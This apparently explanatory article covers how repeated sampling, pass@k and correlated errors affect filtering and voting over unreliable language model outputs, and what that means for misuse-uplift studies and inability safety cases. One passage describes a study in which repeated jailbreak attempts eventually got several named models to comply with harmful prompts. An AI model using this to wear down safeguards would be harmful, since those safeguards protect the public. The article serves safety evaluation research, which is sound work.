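# Correlated errors and output diversity as limits on filtering unreliable language models

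## What does filtering an unreliable model require?

A large language model writes text by picking each word at random, using probabilities it learned in training, so the same prompt can produce a good answer one time and a bad one the next. Before releasing a new model, developers often test whether it could help someone do harm, for instance by having it look for exploitable flaws in software. They run each task repeatedly and count the successes. If the model fails most trials, it is natural to conclude that it gives no real help.

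An unreliable model can still be useful if the user can recognise a good output, because the user can send the same prompt repeatedly, discard the failures and keep a success. Researchers usually call this repeated sampling, or best-of-n when they use a scoring rule to choose the output. Here, "filtering" means any version in which one good sample is enough.

Let p be the per-task success rate, the probability that one sample (one complete output) solves a particular task. If samples are independent, k of them all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p = 0.05, the probability of at least one success in sixty samples is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. An evaluator who stopped after ten samples would see no successes about 60% of the time.

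If each sample succeeds with a small probability p, it takes roughly 3/p samples to reach a 95% chance of at least one success. The method works for any p above zero, but a smaller p requires more samples. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) point out in *Large Language Monkeys* that with unlimited samples, any model that gives every sequence of words some probability would solve every problem. So the useful question is whether p is high enough for success within the number of attempts someone can make and check.

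Brown and colleagues identify two requirements: at least one sample must be good, and someone or something must pick it out. They measure the first as coverage, the share of problems that at least one sample solves. Research on correlated errors and output diversity bears on this first requirement, but the second is also a serious obstacle. When Brown and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct competition maths problems, coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000, while the best results from voting or a learned scoring model rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%. Voting returns the most common answer, and *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that when this answer is wrong, extra samples only make it more certain to win. A checker that makes mistakes has a related problem when correct outputs are rare. Suppose it passes every correct output and 5% of the wrong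 ones. If 5% of all outputs are correct, about half of those it passes are correct, but if only 0.5% are correct, that share falls to about a tenth. Slow testing also makes filtering difficult, so a laboratory protocol that takes a month to try out is harder to filter than code that either runs or crashes, even for someone who can recognise success.

### Sampling and temperature

A model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. For every token v in its vocabulary it computes a score z(v), and a formula known as the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Temperature, written T, is a setting that divides the scores first, as *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) sets out:

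P(v) = exp(z(v)/T) / Σ exp(z(w)/T), where the sum runs over all tokens w.

Sampling at temperature T raises each token's original probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 at T = 1. At T = 0.5 they become 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02, and at T = 2 they become 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. As T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1, and the model gives the same output every time (greedy decoding). Filtering needs a temperature above zero, because sixty identical answers offer no more choice than one.

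Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, measured how p depends on temperature for four openly available models on coding, mathematics and questions about what characters in a story believe. They typically drew 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. On nearly every question, the model either always succeeds at temperature zero and does worse as temperature rises, or always fails at zero, improves up to a single peak and then declines. In the second case, an evaluator who tests only at temperature zero will record a failure no matter how many times they repeat the run. Such cases are common enough to matter. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), greedy decoding missed 186 problems, but pools of 16 samples contained the right answer to 79% of them.

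The best temperature also depends on how many samples the user will draw. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, found for one of their smaller models that 0.2 was best for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred. A high temperature makes the average sample worse but the samples more varied, and the variety helps a user who needs only one success. Orly and colleagues calculated that the best possible mix of temperatures beats any fixed temperature by about 10% at some numbers of attempts, but that retuning a single temperature to the number of attempts recovers much of that gain.

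### What training does to the probabilities

Temperature only sharpens or flattens probabilities that training has already set, and training has several stages. In pre-training a model learns to predict text from an enormous and varied collection; the result is a base model, which knows a lot but does not reliably follow instructions. Everything after that is post-training:

- **Supervised fine-tuning** continues training on demonstrations, pairs of a prompt and a good response, so that the model learns to answer in the expected form.
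- **Preference training** pushes the model towards responses that people like better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward based on human judgements does this; direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected response.
- **Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR)** replaces the human judgement with an automatic check, such as a comparison with the known answer to a maths problem, and makes outputs that pass more likely.

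This order is a convention, and developers don't always follow it. Among the open models that *Represented but misread* (2026) compares, OLMo 2 went through fine-tuning, then DPO, then RLVR. Apertus 1.5 had reinforcement learning before DPO, and one branch of OLMo 3 went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

Post-training can complicate filtering by making samples more alike, even as it raises the chance that a single sample is good. *What Broke & Why* (2026) stresses a further limit of RLVR, which is that it cannot reinforce an attempt that the model never makes.

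### Pass@k

The standard measure of success over several attempts is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k samples solves a task, usually averaged over a set of tasks. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. One could estimate it by drawing k samples per task and counting the tasks with a success, but with small k the result jumps about from run to run. Chen and colleagues instead drew a larger number n of samples for each task, counted the c correct ones, and computed

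pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain no correct one. Say a model gets 2 of 10 samples right and we want pass@5. There are C(10, 5) = 252 groups of five, of which C(8, 5) = 56 consist entirely of failures, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%.

Plugging the observed rate of 0.2 into the earlier formula gives 1 − 0.8^5, about 67%, but this method underestimates pass@k on average. The observed rate varies around the true p, and because (1 − p)^k is convex in p, this variation raises the average estimate of the chance that all k samples fail. The combinatorial formula is right on average, provided that the n samples are independent draws for the same prompt and n is at least k. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) adds that n should be reasonably large relative to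 k for the estimate to be stable.

Chen and colleagues developed the estimator to test Codex, an early model for writing programs, on 164 short programming problems. Codex solved 28.8% of them with one sample and 70.2% with a hundred. The chance p that a single sample was correct varied widely between problems. It was 0.9 for adding one to each number in a list, 0.17 for summing the odd numbers in even positions, and 0.005 for undoing a simple cipher that rotates letters in groups of three. For a 95% chance of at least one correct sample, the three problems need 2, 17 and 598 samples respectively.

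Brown and colleagues later tested repeated sampling on a much larger scale. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. On competitive programming problems, the small model Gemma-2B rose from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000. The eight Pythia models, which had probably seen less code in training, solved none of the same problems in 10,000 attempts each. Unlike ten failures, 10,000 failures are decent evidence that a model can't solve a problem.

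Some of these gains may come from lucky guesses, though. On maths problems, coverage for Pythia-160M, a tiny model by current standards, rose from 0.27% with one sample to 57% with 10,000. Many of the answers are short numbers, which 10,000 guesses can often hit by chance. Guessing is unlikely to produce a working program of several hundred lines, so coverage on short-answer questions is a poor guide to coverage on tasks whose output has many parts that must all be right.

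The formula 1 − (1 − p)^k holds for a single task with its own success rate p. Bay and Yearick prove that using the average success rate over many tasks gives only an upper bound on average coverage, because tasks differ in difficulty and samples for the same task therefore tend to succeed or fail together.

### Uplift and the inability argument

Misuse uplift is how much a model increases a person's ability to cause harm, compared with the other means available to them. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose measuring it in experiments with at least three conditions: people using ordinary tools such as web search, the model alone, and people using the model. Their uplift ratio, U, is the score of people with the model divided by the score of people without it. If people score zero without the model and above zero with it, U is infinite, which they treat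 as a warning that the model has made a new capability available. A second ratio, S, divides the score of people with the model by either the score of people without it or the score of the model alone, whichever is higher. It shows whether the combination outperforms both.

Filtering can make the joint score much higher than the model's own. Suppose that nobody can do a task unaided and that the model alone succeeds in one run out of twenty. Participants with the model may draw sixty independent samples and can recognize a success. The model scores 0.05 and the participants about 0.95, so S is 19 and U is infinite. The participants contributed only repeated sampling and the ability to judge the result. An evaluator who had only the model-alone score would have reported a 95% failure rate.

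The published experiments are too limited to show how often this happens. In the table Vaccaro and colleagues compiled, U ranges from 0.94, for 15 teams planning a biological attack, to 2.5, for participants who drafted acquisition plans with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. An OpenAI study with 100 participants found a U of 1.15, which was not statistically significant. Several of the studies don't disclose how many people took part. Vaccaro and colleagues want future studies to set in advance, and where possible vary, the conditions likely to increase uplift. Two of the conditions they list, computation at the time of use and the chance for repeated interaction, affect how much filtering a participant can do.

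Since such trials are slow and costly, developers rely heavily on arguing that a model is safe because it lacks the capability that a harm would require, whatever safeguards surround it. This inability argument can form the core of a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system's risk is acceptable. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) develop an inability argument for cyberattacks. They start from the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and narrow it to specific threats, for example that the model lets a technically minded amateur find vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure as well as someone with one to three years of professional experience. They define uplift as that step from one tier of attacker to the next. They then choose proxy tasks, which are capture-the-flag exercises where the solver must find a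 hidden string, and compare the model's score with a threshold based on how well human attackers at each tier perform.

Goemans and colleagues don't specify a number of attempts. The closest they come is requiring evaluators to draw out the model's capabilities as fully as the attacker in question foreseeably could. Their definition of a realistic test setting includes a compute budget, and their account of the most demanding testing covers prompts, tools, supporting software and further training, but does not mention drawing many samples. One can fairly read repeated attempts into the requirement, since asking again is about the easiest technique there is. But an evaluator could also follow the template with one run per task and believe they had met the requirement. This omission matters more in capture-the-flag exercises, because the solver can use the flag to identify a successful attempt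 without extra effort.

The template gives its amateur attacker up to $1,000 and several weeks. In 2024, Brown and colleagues paid about $0.17 for each attempt by Claude 3.5 Sonnet to fix a software fault. At that price, $1,000 buys about 5,900 attempts. If the attempts are independent, that is enough for a 95% chance of at least one success even when p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is only about 1 in 2,000. An attempt at a real intrusion would probably cost much more, but even at $10 each the budget covers 100 attempts, and p need only be about 3% for the same 95% chance.

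## How can independent samples still fail together?

The attacker's odds in that budget calculation depend on the attempts being independent. Repeated samples from one prompt are independent, because each run draws at random from the same probabilities and nothing carries over from earlier runs. Yet on any large test, the failures cluster on particular tasks. A model may fail some tasks in all twenty attempts and hardly ever fail others, and after ten failures on a task, the eleventh attempt usually fails too.

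Samples can be independent and still cluster like this because tasks differ in difficulty. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, illustrate the point with coins. Suppose two coins each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, and someone picks the condition at random before tossing both. Each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, rather than 0.5² = 0.25. Neither coin affects the other, but tails on one makes it slightly more likely that the shared condition favours tails.

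With a language model, the task takes the place of the condition. Samples for a given task are independent, but samples for a task picked at random are correlated, because each failure is evidence that the task is hard. The same correlation applies for someone who has a particular task but doesn't know p, the model's success rate on it. They can't assume that the model's average success rate applies to their task, and each failed attempt should lower their estimate of p.

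### Three tests with the same average

For a whole set of tasks, the formula from the previous section becomes

average pass@k = 1 − E[(1 − p)^k],

where E stands for the average over tasks. Pass@1 depends only on the mean of p. For larger k the whole distribution of p matters, and two tests with the same pass@1 can have very different pass@k. Here are three tests on which a model scores 10% with one sample:

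| How p varies between tasks | pass@1 | pass@20 | pass@1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task has p = 0.1 | 10% | 88% | 100% (rounded) |
| p follows a Beta(0.1, 0.9) distribution | 10% | 31% | 53% |
| A tenth of the tasks have p = 1, the rest p = 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Users can't tell from a 10% average success rate alone whether repeated sampling will help. If each sample has a 10% chance of solving any given task, repeated sampling will eventually solve every task. But if the model always solves 10% of the tasks and always fails the rest, sampling again won't solve any more of them.

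The Beta distribution, with parameters α and β, is a standard way to describe probabilities that vary. Its mean is α/(α + β). When α and β are both below 1, most of the weight is near 0 and 1. Under Beta(0.1, 0.9), about half the tasks have p below 0.001, and about 8% have p above 0.5.

### Why the Beta case improves so slowly

The density of the Beta distribution is p^(α−1)(1 − p)^(β−1)/B(α, β), where B(α, β) is the constant that makes the total probability 1. Multiplying by (1 − p)^k, the chance that k samples all fail, gives the same shape with β + k in place of β. The average share of tasks still unsolved after k samples is therefore

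E[(1 − p)^k] = B(α, β + k)/B(α, β) = Γ(β + k)Γ(α + β) / (Γ(α + β + k)Γ(β)),

where Γ, the gamma function, extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. Since Γ(x + 1) = xΓ(x), this is the same as multiplying together the k fractions (β + j)/(α + β + j), for j from 0 to k − 1.

Each fraction is the chance that the next sample fails given that the previous j samples failed. For Beta(0.1, 0.9), the chance that the next sample succeeds is 0.1/(j + 1), which is 10% for the first sample, 5% after one failure, 1% after nine failures and 0.1% after 99. This chance falls, even though the model hasn't changed, because the user learns from the failures that the task is probably one of the hard ones.

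When k is large, the ratio Γ(β + k)/Γ(α + β + k) is close to k^(−α), so the unsolved share is approximately

[Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × k^(−α).

This is a power law, which falls much more slowly than the exponential (1 − p)^k. With α = 0.1, halving the unsolved share takes 2^10, or 1,024, times as many samples. Reaching 95% coverage takes 29 samples if every task has p = 0.1, but about five trillion if p varies across tasks according to Beta(0.1, 0.9).

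A rougher argument gives the same result. After k samples, the model has probably solved the tasks with p well above 1/k but not those with p well below it, so the unsolved share should be close to the share of tasks with p below 1/k. Under Beta(0.1, 0.9), 49% of tasks have p below 1/1,000, and 47% remain unsolved after 1,000 samples. Success over many attempts depends on the number of tasks with tiny but non-zero p, and an ordinary accuracy score contains almost no information about them.

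### Coverage curves of real models

In their repeated-sampling experiments, Brown and colleagues found that coverage often grew almost in proportion to the logarithm of the number of samples, k. The curve log(c) ≈ ak^b fitted coverage c well for most models and tasks, but poorly for some, such as Llama-3-8B-Instruct on formal proofs. With k on a logarithmic scale, models from the same family had curves of similar slope, shifted sideways. To go from one level of coverage to another, weak and strong models in a family therefore need to multiply their samples by about the same factor.

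Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, noticed that this is odd, because the chance that all k samples fail on any single task shrinks exponentially, and the average might be expected to do the same. They looked at two datasets. The first was Brown and colleagues' samples from the Pythia models on 128 competition maths problems. The second came from a study of jailbreaking (getting a model to comply with a request that its developer trained it to refuse) and covered repeated attempts on 159 harmful prompts against Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3 8B Instruct. In both, the chance that every attempt failed fell exponentially on each problem or prompt, while the average over them generally followed a power law.

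Schaeffer and colleagues traced the power law to the hardest tasks. They proved that, under mild conditions, −log of the average success rate follows a power law with exponent b if and only if the density of tasks near p = 0 behaves like p^(b−1). This quantity nearly equals the unsolved share once that share is small. If p follows a Beta distribution, the exponent is α. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the exponent is 1, and doubling the number of samples halves the unsolved share.

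Llama 3 8B Instruct was an exception that supports the explanation. Its average jailbreaking success rose faster than any power law. The attackers jailbroke it on every prompt within their sampling budget, so there was no tail of nearly impossible prompts to slow the rise. The maths data are weaker evidence because some of the Pythia models' correct answers may be lucky guesses, which are not an obvious explanation for the jailbreaking results.

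Levi had already fitted a Beta distribution to Brown and colleagues' curves in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024). Levi works with the probability of failure, which swaps the two parameters. In the notation used here, the fits gave α of about 0.35 and β between 2 and 20. At α = 0.35, halving the unsolved share takes about seven times as many samples, which is a large increase but far below the factor of 1,024 in the Beta(0.1, 0.9) example.

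Levi also multiplies the curve by a maximum coverage, which may be below 100%. This matters for ruling out success, because a Beta distribution alone gives practically every task some chance, so coverage approaches 100% as samples increase. A maximum below 100% implies that some tasks have p = 0 and that repeated sampling will never solve them. Ten thousand samples can't establish that a given task has p = 0, because a task with p = 1 in 10 million would almost certainly fail every time too.

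There is another way to get the same curves. Levi considers a model in which attempts on the same task are themselves correlated, so that k attempts count as only

k_eff = 1 + 1/2^κ + 1/3^κ + … + 1/k^κ

independent ones, where κ controls how quickly extra attempts lose their value. Suppose κ = 1 and every task has a success rate of 0.1. A thousand attempts then count as about 7.5, and the resulting coverage is 32% at 20 attempts and 55% at 1,000. Those figures are very close to the 31% and 53% in the table, which came from fully independent attempts on tasks of varying difficulty. A coverage curve alone therefore can't tell us whether the tasks vary or the attempts depend on each other. For separate runs of one prompt, though, we know that the attempts are independent because of how the sampling works, and the exponential decline that Schaeffer and colleagues found on single problems is what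 independence predicts. Levi's alternative would suit attempts that influence one another, as when a model sees its earlier tries.

Some clusters of failures come from faults in the test. Llama-3-70B-Instruct failed all 10,000 attempts on only one of the 128 grade-school maths problems that Brown and colleagues used, and the answer key for that problem was wrong. They also checked 122 competitive programming problems and found 35 whose test cases rejected solutions that the dataset lists as correct. A faulty check can push p close to zero for a task that the model can do, but it would not hold back a person doing the real task.

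### Correlation and effective sample size

To put a number on the clustering, take two samples for the same randomly chosen task and score each one 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Let m be the mean of p. Each score has variance m(1 − m). Both samples succeed with probability E[p²], which exceeds m² by the variance of p. The correlation between the two scores is therefore

r = Var(p)/(m(1 − m)).

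Statisticians call this the intraclass correlation. It is 0 if every task has the same p and 1 if p is always 0 or 1. If p follows a Beta(α, β) distribution, it equals 1/(α + β + 1), which is 0.5 for Beta(0.1, 0.9).

Correlated samples carry less information about an average than independent ones do. The average of n samples for one task has the same variance as the average of

n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

independent samples, a number known as the effective sample size. As n grows, it approaches 1/r and stops there. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, gives the example of a committee whose members' errors have a correlation of 0.1. Even with a thousand members, its vote share is no more stable than that of about ten independent voters.

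This is useful for measuring a model's average accuracy. Suppose an evaluator draws 20 samples on each of 50 tasks and r is 0.5. The 1,000 samples give about as much information as 95 independent ones, and the standard error of the average is about 3 percentage points. Treating all the samples as independent would give a standard error of 1 point. The evaluator could reduce the error by adding tasks, since more samples per task would barely help.

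Effective sample size is a bad guide to filtering, however. With r = 0.5, a thousand samples for one task have an effective size of two. With p = 0.1, the usual formula then gives a coverage of 1 − 0.9², or 19%, but coverage under Beta(0.1, 0.9) is 53%. A test on which 18% of the tasks have p = 0.55 and the rest have p = 0 also has a mean of 0.1 and a correlation of 0.5, so the effective sample size is the same, but coverage can never exceed 18% however many samples the user draws.

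The calculation can also overestimate coverage. If half the tasks have p = 0.2 and the other half p = 0, then r is 0.11 and a thousand samples have an effective size of about nine. The formula predicts 61% coverage, but the true maximum is 50%.

These errors arise because r depends on the variance of p, which hardly changes if we replace p = 0 with p = 0.001. Over a thousand attempts, however, that change raises the chance of at least one success from 0 to 63%. A high correlation between samples therefore doesn't prove that filtering will fail. To judge that, we need to know how many tasks have p so close to zero that no practical number of attempts will solve them.

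### Why voting has an error floor

Voting is more vulnerable to correlation because it depends on the average sample. On a question with two possible answers, the share of correct samples approaches p as the number of samples grows, so the majority ends up right if p is above one half and wrong if it is below. With unlimited samples, the error rate therefore equals the share of tasks on which p is below one half. Aksu proves this for any group of voters with shared causes of error, leaving aside exact ties.

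If p, the chance that a sample is correct, follows a Beta(0.1, 0.9) distribution across two-answer questions, about 8% of the questions would have p above one half. A majority vote over unlimited samples would therefore get about 8% right, compared with 10% for a single sample. A user who could recognise the right answer would find it on 53% of the questions with a thousand samples. On a single question with p = 0.4, twenty samples will almost certainly include a correct answer, but a large enough vote will almost certainly choose the wrong one.

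This floor appears when some tasks have p below one half. Correlation alone does not create it. If p varied between 0.6 and 0.9 across tasks, the samples would be correlated, but a vote over enough samples would still be right on all of them.

When a question has many possible answers, the correct one wins a vote if it is more common than each wrong one. So p = 0.2 can be enough if the errors are scattered, but not if the same wrong answer appears in more than 20% of samples. As samples are added, the vote soon settles on each task's most common answer, right or wrong, which is why voting gained almost nothing beyond about 100 samples on the maths problems that Brown and colleagues used.

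### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Software engineers ran into this problem decades before language models existed. In N-version programming, several people or teams write a program to the same specification without consulting each other, and a system runs all the versions and takes the majority output. Engineers hoped that independent authors would make independent mistakes, so that a majority of versions would almost never fail together.

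Eckhardt and Lee showed why this was too optimistic. They defined θ(x) as the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on input x. If two programs and an input are chosen at random, the probability that both programs fail is the variance of θ plus the square of its mean. Failures are therefore independent only if θ is the same for practically every input. The mixture account of language model samples has the same structure, with tasks in place of inputs and samples in place of programs.

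The problem remains even when failures are rare. Eckhardt and Lee gave an example, with invented numbers they thought reasonable, in which each program failed on 2 inputs in 10,000 on average. If failures were independent, five programs would be enough to keep the chance of a wrong majority below one in a billion. With the variation in θ that they assumed, reaching that level took seventeen. They also derived an error floor for voting, which exists because a large vote will fail on any input that more than half of all programmers would get wrong. In another of their examples, the system was most reliable with seven programs and got worse with more.

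In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. The assumption mattered in practice because the Airbus A310 already used two separately developed programs to control its slats and flaps. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran all the programs on the same million test cases.

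Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst got more than 99% of the cases right. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If the programs had failed independently, there would have been about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on a software engineering blog. Knight and Leveson found that about half of all the faults involved two or more programs. Four students had assumed that comparing the cosines of angles was always equivalent to comparing the angles, but the computer's rounding makes this false in borderline cases. Others had missed one of the possible arrangements when checking whether three points lay on a line.

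Programs that share a mistake may still fail on different inputs, though. The cosine mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four programs, but more than one of them failed on the same case only eight times. Two programs can also fail on the same difficult input because of unrelated faults.

Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it. The experiment covered one application and short programs, and the original paper said that it did not show that N-version programming was useless. In *Modelling software design diversity* (2001), Littlewood, Popov and Strigini described the independence assumption as untenable. They also thought that multiple versions clearly made software somewhat more reliable, though nobody agreed on how much.

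Knight and Leveson's results show that this gain can be large despite correlation. No more than eight of the 27 programs failed on any one test case, so a majority vote of all 27, or a user who could pick out a correct output, would have made no errors in a million cases. The excess of shared failures would have hurt a system of two or three programs far more.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents from five vendors. The agents wrote 69 programs from the same specification, 23 each in Pascal, Python and Rust, and 21 of the 69 failed the acceptance test. Shape of Code compares the number of cases on which two or more programs failed with the number that independence would predict. The observed and predicted numbers were 426 and 6 for Pascal, 424 and 57 for Python, and 424 and 6 for Rust. The observed numbers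 are so similar that the same few hundred inputs may have caused failures in all three languages, although totals alone can't prove it. If so, switching language did little to make the errors more varied.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to programs developed by different methods. Each method has its own θ. The probability that two programs from different methods fail together is the product of their average failure rates plus the covariance of the two θ functions. The covariance is positive if both methods have trouble with the same inputs, which makes joint failures more common than independence would predict. It can be negative if they have trouble with different inputs, which makes joint failures rarer. For a language model, a different prompt or a second model could serve as the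 different method. This alternative would help most on tasks where the original prompt almost never works, provided that its own success rate on those tasks is appreciably higher.

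## How often does one model repeat the same wrong answer?

Two samples that fail on the same task may give the same wrong answer or different ones. The difference hardly matters for filtering, because one success is enough. Repetition can even save work, because a user who receives sixteen copies of one wrong answer only has to check it once.

For voting, the difference can decide the outcome, because scattered errors split the wrong votes and repeated errors don't.

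### Measuring repetition

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, a single-author preprint, measures repetition with the collision index. This is the probability that two wrong answers drawn for the same problem are identical. If a problem has n wrong samples, and n_a of them give the particular wrong answer a, the index is

C = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1)),

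where the sum runs over the different wrong answers. Suppose six samples are wrong, four of them give the answer 12, and the other two give 7 and 30. The index is (4 × 3)/(6 × 5) = 0.4. It would be 1 if all six matched and 0 if all six differed. A problem needs at least two wrong samples to have an index, and Althoubi averages over the problems that do.

The answer format affects the index. A four-option question has three wrong options, so errors spread evenly over them would match a third of the time. With ten options they would match a ninth of the time, and with open-ended answers hardly ever. An index of 0.5 is therefore much further above the rate expected from evenly spread errors on an open-ended maths problem than on a four-option question.

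### The same model with reasoning on and off

Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer. They are usually also trained differently from other models, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the reasoning. Althoubi avoided this problem by using Qwen3, an openly available family of models with a setting that turns reasoning on or off without changing the weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

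Althoubi tested versions of Qwen3 with 8 billion and 32 billion weights (8B and 32B) on 1,171 problems, drawing eight samples per problem in each mode. MATH-500, AIME and AMC are sets of competition maths problems with open-ended answers. GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions with four options, and MMLU-Pro has questions with ten. The whole study has 74,944 samples from eight models, and half of those samples are from the Qwen3 comparison.

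In the table, the first number in each pair is with reasoning off and the second is with it on. "Matched problems" are those on which both modes gave at least two wrong answers.

| Benchmark and model | Collision index | Collision index, matched problems | Problems with under half the samples correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, 8B | 0.379 → 0.509 | 0.374 → 0.457 | 11.4% → 3.4% |
| MATH-500, 32B | 0.297 → 0.487 | 0.297 → 0.453 | 11.8% → 3.0% |
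| AIME, 8B | 0.141 → 0.263 | 0.130 → 0.263 | 79.8% → 17.0% |
| AIME, 32B | 0.096 → 0.193 | 0.099 → 0.193 | 78.7% → 13.9% |
| AMC, 8B | 0.218 → 0.253 | 0.139 → 0.274 | 30.5% → 6.0% |
| AMC, 32B | 0.163 → 0.594 | too few problems | 31.4% → 4.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond, 8B | 0.650 → 0.771 | 0.642 → 0.771 | 47.0% → 33.9% |
| GPQA-Diamond, 32B | 0.609 → 0.744 | 0.649 → 0.746 | 38.8% → 27.3% |
| MMLU-Pro, 8B | 0.601 → 0.748 | 0.620 → 0.744 | 21.4% → 15.0% |
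| MMLU-Pro, 32B | 0.590 → 0.771 | 0.678 → 0.766 | 18.6% → 11.4% |

The collision index rose in all ten comparisons. If reasoning had no effect and the comparisons were independent, that would happen about one time in a thousand. But they aren't fully independent, because they reuse two models and the same problems. The individual estimates are also noisy, so the evidence comes from the consistent direction of the changes rather than from any single comparison. Four of the 95% confidence intervals for the change contain zero, including the one for MATH-500 at 8B, which runs from −0.04 to +0.29.

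Reasoning made the models much more accurate, which could bias the comparison. On MATH-500, the 8B model had two or more wrong samples on only 25 problems with reasoning on, compared with 117 with it off. Those 25 are probably unusually hard, and a hard problem may have one wrong answer that the model tends to give in either mode. The average index could then rise even if reasoning had no effect on the errors for any given problem. To test this, Althoubi matched the problems by keeping only those that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes. The index still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough problems. The median rise was 0.124, against 0.133 before matching, so the change in problems explains little of the effect.

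Althoubi also counted distinct answers. On MATH-500, turning on reasoning reduced the 8B model's count from 522 to 339. This is weaker evidence, because a more accurate model makes fewer errors and so has fewer chances to produce different ones.

Both modes use the same trained weights, so the experiment measures the effect of writing out the reasoning. It can't show whether reinforcement learning, or any other stage of training, concentrates errors. Althoubi's other four models come from different families, so they are less useful for isolating a cause. On MATH-500, all four reasoning models in the study had a higher index than all four non-reasoning models. On each multiple-choice benchmark, the reasoning model had the higher index in 14 of the 16 pairings of a reasoning model with a non-reasoning one.

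### Why voting loses less than expected

Voting should work less well when a model repeats the same wrong answer more often. If three of eight samples are correct and the five wrong ones all differ, the correct answer wins the vote. If four of the wrong ones match, it loses. But if five of the eight are correct, the correct answer wins even if the three wrong ones match.

Reasoning therefore has two opposite effects on voting. On a problem that the model usually gets wrong, repeating the same wrong answer more often makes that answer more likely to win. But reasoning also reduced the share of problems with fewer than half the samples correct, from 36.9% to 13.6% on average over the ten comparisons.

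Althoubi argues that these effects roughly cancel. On MATH-500, voting over eight samples raised the 8B model's accuracy from 84.4% to 89.4% with reasoning off, and from 94.8% to 96.4% with it on. The first gain is three times as large, but the model also made three times as many errors with reasoning off. Voting removed 32% of the errors with reasoning off and 31% with it on. The average was about 25% for both the four reasoning models and the four non-reasoning models.

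The match is weaker on the other four benchmarks. Across them, voting removed 16% of the errors for reasoning models and 9% for the others. There is also little direct evidence that repeated wrong answers outvote correct ones. When one to three of the eight samples were correct, voting chose the right answer 6.7% of the time for the 8B model with reasoning on and 13.0% with it off. The difference is in the expected direction, but the reasoning models had few such problems, and the comparison across all eight models was not statistically significant. The experiment therefore gives fairly good evidence that reasoning concentrates errors, but much weaker evidence about how this affects voting.

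### How voting can hurt most questions and still raise accuracy

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) compares the expected accuracy of a 64-sample vote with that of a single sample on each of the 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond. Bahuguna drew at least 64 samples per question from two small non-reasoning models. This is also a single-author preprint, although a workshop accepted its first version, which included the main voting results.

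Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the losses are mostly small and the gains are sometimes large. If 20% of samples are correct and 60% agree on one wrong answer, a vote over many samples reduces the chance of a right answer from 20% to almost zero. If the correct answer leads with 45%, the same vote raises its chance to nearly 100%, a gain of about 55 points, which outweighs two losses of about 20 points each.

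The headline percentages therefore make voting look worse than it was on average. On many of the questions where voting did harm, a single sample would probably have been wrong anyway. Llama's accuracy was also close to the 25% expected from guessing, so its result is weaker evidence of what happens when a model knows something about the subject.

Still, agreement among these models' samples was a poor guide to whether the majority answer was right. When at least three quarters of Qwen's samples agreed, the majority answer was right only 52.5% of the time. Llama's accuracy in such cases was 28.6%, slightly lower than when its samples disagreed most. Bahuguna tried a rule that accepted the answer if eight samples mostly agreed and otherwise drew all 64. The rule saved samples but didn't improve accuracy.

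A user might instead pick the sample in which the model was most certain. Bahuguna tested this on Qwen by comparing the probability of the option letter it chose with that of the next most likely letter. Even in samples that differed from the majority answer, the chosen letter was typically at least 780 million times as probable as the next. Among samples for the same question, this ratio was not detectably higher for correct answers than for wrong ones.

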